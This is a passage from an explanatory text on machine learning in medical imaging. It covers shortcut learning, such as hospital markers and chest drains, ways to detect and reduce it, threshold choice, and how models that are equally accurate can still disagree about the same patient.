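Neither a weight penalty nor early stopping helps when a misleading pattern runs through all the data. If the penalty for the eight X-rays is 0.05 × (w₁² + w₂²), training settles at weights of about 0.37 for opacity and 1.55 for the machine. The penalty keeps the weights finite, but the machine still determines the output in every case. A stronger penalty shrinks both weights, but the opacity weight never exceeds half the machine weight. Early stopping doesn't help because the machine already determines the output after the first training step. Puli and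 colleagues also found that a squared-weight penalty did not prevent the problem in their simulation.

### Starting from a pretrained network

A large network needs more labelled scans than most developers can pay for, so they often start with a network already trained on another task. This first round of training is called pretraining, and it may not require any diagnoses. For example, a program can hide part of each image and train the network to fill in the gap, using the missing pixels as the label. The developers then replace the network's last layer and continue training it on labelled medical examples. This second round is called fine-tuning.

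*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images. Some developers update all the parameters, which is called full fine-tuning, while others freeze most of them and train only the last layers or a small set of added parameters. In one study of CT scans, full fine-tuning adjusted 62.1 million parameters, while a method that adds new ones adjusted 68,100. The second method was slightly less accurate than full fine-tuning when trained on one labelled scan and slightly more accurate when trained on ten or thirty.

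The review found that no choice was consistently best, and their results are hard to predict. In one comparison, retraining the last two blocks of the pretrained model MedSigLIP raised its accuracy only from 94.4% to 94.8%. The same procedure reduced the accuracy of RETFound, a model pretrained on images of the retina, from 86.8% to 77.1%. In another comparison, on brain tumour tissue, full fine-tuning and a frozen network did about equally well on local data, but the frozen network did better on images from elsewhere.

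Pretraining makes it harder to tell where a rule came from. Some of the rule's features come from images that the device maker may never have seen, and fine-tuning may leave those features almost unchanged. Published studies often don't report how much of the network the medical examples could change. Of the 705 studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, only 68 gave the number or share of parameters trained.

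### Choosing one model

Developers have to choose some settings themselves, including the learning rate, the strength of the penalty, the number of layers and when to stop training. They usually train many candidates with different settings and keep the one that does best on the tuning set. If data are scarce, they may use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, ten parts, train ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and average the results on the parts left out.

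The top candidate's tuning score overstates its accuracy because luck helps determine which candidate scores highest. Suppose that 20 candidates are each right for 80% of patients in general and make their mistakes independently. On a tuning set of 100 patients, the best of them will typically score about 87%. Candidates trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but developers still need an untouched test set to measure it. If the tuning patients come from the training hospital, a rule that relied on the portable machine would score highest.

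### Setting the threshold

The chosen model still needs a threshold. The textbook value of 0.5 weights a missed case and a false alarm equally, although for most diseases one is worse than the other.

The following invented figures are for 1,000 tuning patients, 100 of whom are ill. The model is well calibrated, so its scores can be read as risks.

| Threshold | Alerts | Missed cases | False alarms |
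|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 72 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 130 | 42 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 280 | 21 | 201 |
| 0.05 | 480 | 7 | 387 |

Each reduction in the threshold catches more of the ill patients but adds more false alarms per additional case. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 30 more cases and adds 60 false alarms, or two per case. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 catches 14 more cases and adds 186 false alarms, or about 13 per case. The model's parameters and its ranking of the patients are the same in every row. Only a model that ranks patients better could reduce both missed cases and false alarms at once.

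If a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worthwhile when the patient's risk p satisfies

p × r > 1 − p, that is, p > 1 / (1 + r).

If r is 10, the threshold should be about 0.09. Of the four thresholds in the table, 0.1 has the lowest total harm, equivalent to 10 × 21 + 201 = 411 false alarms. If r is 20, the best of the four is 0.05. The value of r can't be calculated from the data because it is a judgement about what happens to patients who are missed and to those who have needless tests or treatment. The formula also assumes good calibration, so if the scores are not probabilities, developers have to choose the threshold from a table of actual errors.

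Some devices let the hospital choose the alert threshold, so two hospitals using the same model may get different alerts for the same patient. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance asks makers of such devices to explain who can change the threshold and how the makers chose the available settings. It also asks them to report performance at each setting, including for subgroups where applicable.

### The finished rule, and how far people can read it

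To lock the model, the maker saves its parameters in a file, along with the threshold and the constants used to prepare the inputs. From then on, the software only makes predictions. It has no label to compare its output with, so it computes no loss or gradient, and a wrong answer doesn't change the parameters.

The rule for the eight X-rays is easy to read in this form. After one step it has two weights and only four possible inputs, so all its outputs fit in a short table. The weights mean that an opacity multiplies the rule's odds of disease by e^0.5, or about 1.6, compared with no opacity, and that a portable machine multiplies them by e, or about 2.7, compared with a fixed one. Any radiologist would object to the second figure.

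A deep network is much harder to read. In Miller and Blume's heart-attack network, each input feeds into 180 units, whose results feed into another 180, so no single number represents the effect of that input. The individual parameters do not have a fixed meaning either. In a network whose units replace negative results with zero, an engineer could double all the parameters that determine one unit's output and halve the weights that carry it onward without changing any patient's score. The rule is the function that all the parameters produce together. Listing the rule's output for every possible image is also impossible. If each of 62,500 pixels can have 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has about 150,000 digits.

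In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA asks device makers to describe a model's inputs, features, loss function and parameters in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one. The practitioner could reproduce the decision rule from this description but still might not know which properties of an X-ray raise the score.

Engineers can still calculate a network's exact output for any given image, and they can run the backward pass through to the pixels to see where a small change would alter the score most. The result is often shown as a heat map. If it highlights part of a lung, the cause may be an opacity or a texture typical of portable machines. The FDA's 2020 briefing also mentions techniques for examining the intermediate layers. One such approach is to test whether the machine type can be predicted from the learned features. This can expose the problem in the eight-patient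 example if someone suspects the machine and has a record of which one took each X-ray.

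## When the learned rule relies on something other than the disease

Training gives weight to any feature that brings the scores closer to the labels, as it did with the portable machine in the eight-patient example. When a model uses a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease, researchers call that feature a shortcut.

More data from the same hospitals would not remove a shortcut. With unlimited examples, the rule with the lowest average cross-entropy returns the true share of ill patients for every combination of inputs. If patients imaged on portable machines are ill more often than other patients whose lungs look the same, that rule gives them higher scores, because relying on the machine type reduces the cross-entropy.

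The harm comes when the machine no longer goes with the disease. These are the scores that the rule for the eight X-rays, after one training step, would give at two new hospitals, each with only one type of machine:

| Hospital | Score with an opacity | Score without an opacity | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only fixed machines | 0.44 | 0.32 | Misses every ill patient |
| Only portable machines | 0.68 | 0.56 | Flags every healthy patient |

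Within each hospital, the machine shifts all scores by the same amount, so the ranking depends only on the opacity. If opacities are as common as in the training data, the AUROC is 0.75 at both hospitals, down from a perfect 1 in training. That figure doesn't reveal that the device misses every ill patient at the first hospital and flags every healthy one at the second. A third hospital might X-ray its ill patients on a fixed machine and screen healthy people with a portable one in a van. Every ill patient there would score below every healthy one, so the AUROC would be 0.

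### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this kind of problem in real X-rays, using 158,323 chest images from three sources. They trained a neural network on images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept the images from the third source, a network of hospitals in Indiana, for external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place that supplied none of its training data.

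Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were of inpatients X-rayed on portable machines. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's reports also counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

| Test images | AUROC of the network trained on both hospitals |
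|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the two hospitals together than on either alone. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections, and the NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia. The AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one without, that a model ranks correctly. In the combined test, many pairs had a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai and an image from the NIH without it, so a model could rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule that ignored the images and ranked Mount Sinai above the NIH would have an AUROC of 0.861.

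The network's AUROC was no lower in Indiana than at Mount Sinai or the NIH separately, so the table doesn't show that it became worse at detecting pneumonia when it reached Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading because it made the network seem better at detecting pneumonia than it was at any single site.

To check this explanation, the researchers drew new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on test images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on those from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is clear, but the fall is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.641 runs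 from 0.552 to 0.730.

A separate network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was the metal marker that staff place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but it was not essential. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression could leave traces of the hospital throughout an image.

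Building a device for a single hospital doesn't solve the problem either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The researchers later found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

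### COVID-19 detectors and chest drains

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that their models could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined such models with explanation techniques in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They concluded that the models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and that the models seemed accurate but failed in new hospitals.

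The cause was how people had assembled the data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) reports that in one widely used dataset, almost all the positive images came from a single source, while the negative ones came from other hospitals and other periods. This is a more extreme version of the difference between Mount Sinai and the NIH, because a model could label almost every image correctly just by recognising its source. The features that revealed the source included left-right markers, printed annotations and patterns along the image borders.

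Some shortcuts come from medical treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and many X-rays in public collections were taken after the drain was inserted. The tube is easy to see, whereas the collapse can be subtle. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a network might detect the tube and then miss people who arrive at an emergency department with a collapsed lung and no drain. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) cites later work that found models were less accurate in these untreated patients. It also mentions models that used heart monitor cables to detect atelectasis, in which part of a lung has lost its air.

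Average results can hide this failure. In an invented example, 100 test patients have a collapsed lung, and 80 of them already have a drain. If the device finds 76 of those 80 but only 8 of the 20 without a drain, its sensitivity is 84% overall but 40% for the patients without a drain, who still need a diagnosis.

External validation may not reveal it either. Each hospital has its own markers, but hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that detects drains will also score well on another hospital's archive. Zech and colleagues noted that models of this kind might generalise well and still be of little clinical use. DeGrave and colleagues argued that good results on external data are not enough to show that a model relies on the disease. To find the problem, someone has to record which patients had a drain and calculate the results separately for those with and without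 one.

### Signals that a model contains but may not use

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched for a shortcut inside a network. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, 196 in this case, and combines information from them using components called attention heads. Each head calculates how much weight to give every patch. On the first X-ray the researchers examined, one of the network's 144 heads stood out for putting 35% of its weight on a single corner patch containing printed text. An even spread would have given each patch about 0.5%.

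In 123 of 200 X-rays (62%), this head gave the top left corner more than twice as much weight as the centre of the image. The researchers then filled in the corner with a texture copied from its surroundings. The head's weight on the lungs rose by about half in those 123 images, but not in the others. This is good evidence that the content of the corner caused the head to give it so much weight.

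Muhumuza and Kalenzi next tested whether the head mattered for diagnosis by disabling it in a classifier that sorts X-rays into five categories, such as pneumonia and "no finding". The assigned category changed for 4.9% of images with the corner effect and 5.2% of images without it. Disabling two more suspect heads as well raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%, so in both tests the changes were no more common among images with the corner effect.

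The researchers think this is because the network stores the text signal in many places, so the remaining heads make up for the missing ones. In their view, the shortcut could still cause errors at a hospital with different annotations. The text may instead have little influence on the diagnosis. The researchers argue that the experiment with three heads rules this out, but the result would have been the same if the classifier ignored the text signal.

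Another limitation is that the researchers found the head in a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, which had never been trained to predict diagnoses, but disabled it in classifiers that had been separately fine-tuned on X-rays. When they fine-tuned the original network on 200 images, the effect persisted in 121 of the 123 affected X-rays. But a more direct test would be to erase or swap the text and see whether the classifier's diagnosis changes. The paper reports how erasing the text affected the head's attention, but not whether it changed any diagnosis.

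The disagreement comes from the difference between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses. A patient's hospital is decodable if a second model can predict it from the first model's learned features. The first model uses that information only if changing it, with the patient unchanged, would change the score. A network may compute thousands of features, and its last layer can give nearly zero weight to those that identify the hospital.

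Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, tried to separate information about the disease from information about the hospital in microscope images of breast cancer. The images came from 20 slides from each of four hospitals. Zhang passed them through UNI, a network pretrained on tissue images, and trained two small classifiers on its features. One distinguished two types of breast cancer with an AUROC of 0.982, and the other identified the hospital with an AUROC of 0.948.

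Zhang then inserted a small trainable network between UNI and the classifiers and used adversarial training. At each step, the hospital classifier adjusts its parameters to identify the hospital better, while the inserted network moves its own parameters in the direction that makes this harder. It also has to keep the cancer types distinguishable. The AUROC for the hospital fell to 0.579, not far above chance, but the AUROC for the cancer type fell only to 0.961. (These are the unrounded figures that Phuntsho and colleagues give for the study.)

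Telling the cancers apart therefore required little of the information that identified the hospital. The experiment does not show that the original classifier used hospital information, because Zhang balanced the cancer types and hospitals, so knowing the hospital should have helped little. It also does not show that the new classifier would do better at other hospitals, because the test slides came from the same four hospitals as the training slides. A different classifier might also recover more of the hospital information than Zhang's did.

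Detectable traces of an image's source can cause errors when the training labels are linked to that source. Phuntsho and colleagues describe PathoROB, a test of 20 pretrained pathology networks on tissue images from 34 medical centres. In several of the networks, the features grouped images more strongly by centre than by tissue type. When the researchers deliberately linked the centres to the labels, networks with more access to technical cues about the centre made more errors.

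### Testing for shortcuts

The first check can come before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If one of them can tell the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, a diagnostic model trained on that dataset could use the same property. In COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays put together by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast each revealed whether an image was labeled positive. Neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. This check finds only the potential shortcuts that someone has thought to build a detector for.

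Developers can test a trained diagnostic model on patients for whom the suspected link is absent or reversed. For the eight X-rays, they would need images of ill people taken on fixed machines and of healthy people taken on portable ones. A model that relies on the machine will do badly on these X-rays, while one that relies on the lungs should do about as well as before.

An even better test changes only the suspected feature. In the ScanGen project, which Phuntsho and colleagues review, researchers digitised the same tissue specimens on different scanners, so any difference between the scores for a specimen came from the scanning. The model they tested predicted a genetic marker, EGFR. The standard deviation of its predictions across scanners was 39% of their mean. After the researchers trained it to produce similar features for the same specimen on every scanner, this fell to 12%, and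 the AUROC rose from 0.738 to 0.768. The original model had therefore been using scanner differences that did not improve its performance.

Developers can't test whether a model relies on a patient's sex by rescanning the patient as the other sex, and people often can't see which parts of an image reveal sex. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing heat maps from three models. The first is the model being tested. The second, the balanced model, performs the same task but was trained on data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes. The third predicts sex. Software divides the images into regions and ranks them by their importance to each model. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the sex model's than the balanced model's ranking is, this suggests that the tested model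 uses sex as a shortcut. It isn't proof, because the same part of the chest may be informative about both sex and disease.

### Reducing a model's reliance on them

Müller and Berens compared several ways to stop neural networks from relying on a known shortcut. In one experiment, the networks had to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The researchers selected the training images so that 95% showed either a patient of one sex with effusion or a patient of the other sex without it. In another experiment, the networks had to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, and the artificial shortcut was a filter that removed some of the fine detail from the image. The researchers then tested each network on a balanced set, with no link between shortcut and disease, and on a reversed set, in which 95% of the images had the combinations that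 were rare in training.

| Training method | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, reversed | Eye scans, balanced | Eye scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation penalty | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
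| Rebalancing and distance correlation penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With ordinary training, the AUROC for the reversed X-rays was slightly below chance, much as at the imaginary hospital with the screening van. Rebalancing raised it to 0.84 by repeating the rare combinations in the training data until they were as frequent as the common ones. The two penalties are disentanglement methods, which train the network to divide its features into one set for the disease and another for the shortcut. The loss includes a penalty for any statistical dependence between the sets, which the methods measure in different ways. For the X-rays, the mutual information penalty worked about as well as rebalancing, but training took 52 minutes instead of 2.

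In the benchmark, after ordinary training on the eye scans, a simple classifier could tell from the disease features whether an image had been filtered, with 84% accuracy. Rebalancing reduced this accuracy only to 80%, but raised the AUROC on the reversed scans from 0.74 to 0.90. The network still contained nearly as much information about the filter, but relied on it much less. A test that measured only whether the filter could be decoded from the features would have missed most of the improvement.

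Rebalancing repeats the exceptions in the training data, so the data must contain some. In the benchmark, 5% of the training images were exceptions, but the eight X-rays include none. Even when there are exceptions, repeating them adds no new patients, and a model can memorise the few there are.

All the methods in the table also require someone to identify the shortcut and label it in every training image. If developers know of only one of two shortcuts, the other remains. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to detect effusion on X-rays in which both sex and age were strongly linked to the disease. On a test set with both links reversed, an ordinary network classified 42.6% of images correctly. Networks corrected for only one link averaged 51.0%, which is about chance. A network corrected for both reached 70.4%, and simple rebalancing did about as well, at 70.3%.

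Boland and colleagues tried to reduce the need for labels. They first trained a "teacher" network on a small set of images chosen to be free of the shortcut. They then trained a "student" network on the large, biased dataset, penalizing it when its predictions, including those made from intermediate layers, differed from the teacher's. In many of their tests, the student did about as well as a network trained on unbiased data. This method doesn't require labeling the shortcut in the large dataset, but whoever selects the teacher's images still has to know what the shortcut is.

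### When the shortcut carries clinical information

Although a portable X-ray machine doesn't cause pneumonia, its use can mean that the patient was too ill to leave bed, which a doctor might reasonably take into account. Suppose that a certain faint opacity turns out to be pneumonia in 20% of patients X-rayed on portable machines and 5% of those X-rayed on fixed ones, and that the two groups are the same size (invented figures). A well-calibrated rule that cannot use the machine type gives all of these patients a risk of 12.5%, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Removing the shortcut therefore makes the device worse at a new hospital that uses its machines in the same way, but better at one that uses portable machines for everyone. Developers can't tell from the training data which kind of hospital will buy the device.

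Removing a shortcut can also damage the features that detect the disease. If two hospitals supply equal numbers of images, and 90% of patients are ill at the first and 10% at the second, a feature that detects the disease perfectly also identifies the hospital correctly for 90% of the images. The network can't keep that feature if adversarial training makes the hospital impossible to predict from the network's features. Zhang avoided this conflict by balancing cancer types and hospitals. In Müller and Berens' X-ray experiment, where sex and disease matched in 95% of the training images, the conflict may partly explain why adversarial training reached only 0.64 on the reversed test, compared with 0.72 when rebalancing was added.

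Phuntsho and colleagues make the same point about scanners, staining methods and hospitals. These can leave meaningless traces in an image, but they may also be related to how severe or visible the disease is, or to which patients doctors refer. The reviewers therefore do not treat a hospital AUROC near 0.5 as evidence that a device is reliable.

Performance on the diagnostic task is better evidence. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) compares ten pathology networks before and after further training for robustness. On one task, detecting a sign of faulty DNA repair in colon tumours, the AUROC rose for all ten, by 0.005 to 0.069. In another study that Phuntsho and colleagues review, researchers adapted UNI to make its features more alike across hospitals and tested it on lung cancer images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Its accuracy, averaged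 across the classes, rose from 81.6% to 83.8%.

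## Why equally accurate models can disagree about the same patient

Two models can have the same accuracy on a developer's test set but differ in how much they rely on a shortcut or how they combine real signs of disease. Many possible models usually do well on the test set, and random numbers drawn at the start of training can determine which of them the maker ships. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data.

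Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. If β is 1.25 and D is 1, the rate is 0.25 a day. If β is 0.35 and D is 10, it is also 0.25, so both models fit the early counts equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 2% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 36%. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and the starting value of D in the fitting procedure determined which forecast came out.

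This differs from the problem with the eight X-rays, where relying on the machine type gave the lowest loss, so every training run would have ended with the same bad rule. An underspecified procedure may be able to reach a good rule, but nothing in the data favours it over the others, and repeated runs can fail in different ways.

Researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity" when equally good models give different outputs for the same patient. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, trace the idea to Leo Breiman, who in 2001 called it the "Rashomon effect" after Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of one event. They divide developers' choices into those made for a reason, those made out of habit, and arbitrary ones. The random seed is the clearest arbitrary choice, because a developer has no medical reason to prefer one number to another. The software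 uses this number to generate the network's starting values and the order of the training examples.

### Tests on eyes, skin and kidneys

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. The copies differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning. They were then tested on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Their AUROCs varied more on these photographs than on the ordinary test images, and the smaller sample (287 photographs compared with 3,712) did not explain the difference. Two of the copies had almost the same calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera would therefore get different risk estimates depending on which copy the maker had shipped.

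The copy with the best ordinary test result may not do best elsewhere. The same paper tested 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from people's genes and differ only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants they use. The models' performance on British test participants was almost unrelated to their performance on non-British ones, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order in both groups.

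The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. The researchers checked four types, and in three of them the variation was consistent with chance. In the other, type IV on a six-point scale from pale to dark, chance would produce that much variation about 3% of the time. If the four checks were independent, chance would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

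The third medical test used hospital records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The model predicts whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within the next 48 hours. Doctors diagnose it from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. Most patients have their creatinine measured in a routine morning test, but staff take extra samples at other times from patients they are worried about. The time of a test therefore reflects the hospital's schedule as well as the patient's risk.

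The researchers trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three types of network. On ordinary test data, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6. They then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the 15 versions differed more from one another. Two versions that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different moments. A preliminary experiment suggests that the models did not need the time of day, because a version trained without it did equally well on the ordinary test data.

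### Fifty runs of the same training

The tests on retinas and kidneys mostly show disagreement on altered or unfamiliar data. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) also found disagreement on ordinary test images. They combined five kinds of medical image (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays) with four types of pretrained network. For each of the 20 combinations, they trained 50 models on the same images, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. That made 1,000 models, and they trained another 500 to study the effect of network size.

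In each group of 50, the researchers compared every model with the most accurate one. They could statistically distinguish only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their group, partly because some test sets were small. For one type of network, the best breast ultrasound model got 15 of 156 test images wrong, and another model would have had to get 34 wrong to count as different. A stricter test, which compares two models image by image, distinguished many more. For one network trained on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best. But in every group, at least some models were still indistinguishable from the best.

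The researchers called an image unstable if the 50 models did not all give it the same label. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for one group of blood cell models to 50% for one group of breast ultrasound models. Two models picked at random from that breast ultrasound group gave different labels to only about 11% of the images. This figure is lower because a single differing label out of 50 was enough to make an image unstable. The 11% is more relevant to a patient because it is the chance that a different seed would have changed the result.

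Disagreement tends to fall as accuracy rises, because two models that are both right must agree. When the researchers replaced a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million, accuracy on retinal scans rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of stable images rose by about 10 percentage points. On blood cells, abdominal scans and X-rays, the larger network was little or no more accurate, and stability hardly changed.

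Variation between seeds also makes it harder to tell which of two methods is better. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons in which performance varied between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a typical value in the small imaging studies they reviewed. With that much variation, a method that beats another by one point still has about a 24% chance of being no better on average, even with an unlimited number of test patients.

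### Measuring instability for one patient

Miller and Blume, whose heart-attack models appeared earlier, propose two measures that developers can calculate for each patient. Both require training the model many times.

The prediction interval width is the range that contains the middle 95% of the patient's predicted risks. If those risks run from 4% to 19%, the width is 15 percentage points. The decision flip rate is the share of all pairs of retrained models that fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose that 7 of 10 retrained models give the result "treat" and 3 give "don't treat". Ten models form 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of these disagree, so the flip rate is

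21 / 45 = 0.47.

If one of the ten models differs from the other nine, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree (0.20). An even split produces 25 disagreeing pairs (0.56), the maximum for ten models.

Miller and Blume trained each of their models for predicting death after a heart attack 100 times and applied them to 10,000 other patients. The logistic regressions and the neural networks had similar accuracy and cross-entropy, but the neural networks' predictions for individual patients varied much more. The variation was greatest among high-risk patients. Since only 7% of patients died, the researchers set the treatment threshold at about 7%, so most high-risk patients stayed above it despite the variation, and the decision to treat them usually didn't change.

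The researchers also ran simulations, in which they knew each patient's true risk. These are the results for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, close to the threshold of 53%:

| Training patients | What changed between runs | Width, logistic regression | Width, neural network | Flip rate, logistic regression | Flip rate, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | The patients | 26 points | 49 points | 0.30 | 0.40 |
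| 500 | Only the seed | 0 | 14 points | 0 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | The patients | 8 points | 15 points | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | Only the seed | 0 | 9 points | 0 | 0.07 |

Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of drawing new training patients. In this table, the seed's effect is smaller, at 28% of the width with 500 patients and 60% with 5,000. More data reduced the effect of which patients were in the sample much more than it reduced the effect of the seed.

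The zeros for logistic regression depend on how developers fit the model. It has one best solution for a given dataset, so a solver that finds this solution exactly returns the same risks whatever the seed. When the researchers instead fitted the model in small steps on random batches of patients, the width with 5,000 patients was about 11 points, slightly more than for the neural network.

Developers' choice of model type is another source of disagreement. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five types of model to the same six facts about 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Three of the models had an AUROC of 0.84. At a risk threshold of 2%, chosen to miss very few clots, one of these, a logistic regression, flagged 98% of the patients who had a clot, while another, a neural network,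 flagged only 82%. For one patient, these two models gave risks of 1.1% and 1.2%, but the third, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, gave 2.8%, which would mean further tests.

Much of this disagreement comes from poor calibration at low risks. About 5% of the patients whose predicted risk was below 2% under the neural network actually had a clot, and the penalised regression predicted a risk above 2% for every patient. Recalibrating the models, or giving each its own threshold, would probably remove part of the difference, but it would not make two models rank all patients in the same order.

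### When a new version replaces the old one

An update can replace one good model with another, and the new model may get cases wrong that the old one got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls these cases "negative flips". An update can cause many of them even when it raises average accuracy.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement for Transpara, a commercial device that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for the risk of breast cancer. Versions 1.7 and 2.1 both scored the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. The maker had changed both the network and its training data, so the versions differed in much more than the seed. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed within two years of a screening that did not find them.

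| Cancers | Top score, old version | Top score, new version | Gained the top score | Lost the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 found at screening | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

For cancers found at screening, the new version was clearly better, although 11 women would have lost their top score. For interval cancers, the totals were almost equal, but 47 of the 200 cases changed category. Both radiologists had rated 20 of the 24 cancers that lost the top score as normal, so a high score from the device might have helped. But a top score is not a diagnosis, because each version gave it to about a tenth of all examinations.

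An update can also make a model miss more patients in a particular group. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated an emergency department that lists the 20% of patients most likely to need admission. They compared ordinary retraining with an update that added laboratory results, which only some patients had three hours after arrival. The updated model listed more of the admitted patients overall. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, it listed only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

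Patients without results competed for places on the list with tested patients whose scores had risen. The update also changed the order of the untested patients, even though it added no measurements for them, because refitting the model with the new inputs changed the weights of the old ones. Setting separate thresholds for patients with and without results restored most or all of the lost detections with almost no downside.

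Developers can also train a new model to keep more of the old one's correct rankings. In *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, Ötles and Denton (2023) take all pairs of patients with different outcomes that the old model ranked correctly, and calculate the share that the new model also ranks correctly. Adding this measure to the training goal raised the share by 0.019 in a model that predicts death in hospital patients, without reducing discrimination. Giving the measure too much weight can preserve the old model's errors, since a perfect copy of the old model would score 1 without correcting any of them.

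### Using several models and referring the disputed cases

If a maker has trained several good models anyway, the device can run all of them as a group, called an ensemble. Lockfisch and colleagues tested a strict version of this idea, in which the ensemble returns a result only if all its models agree. Otherwise it gives no result, and a doctor decides without it.

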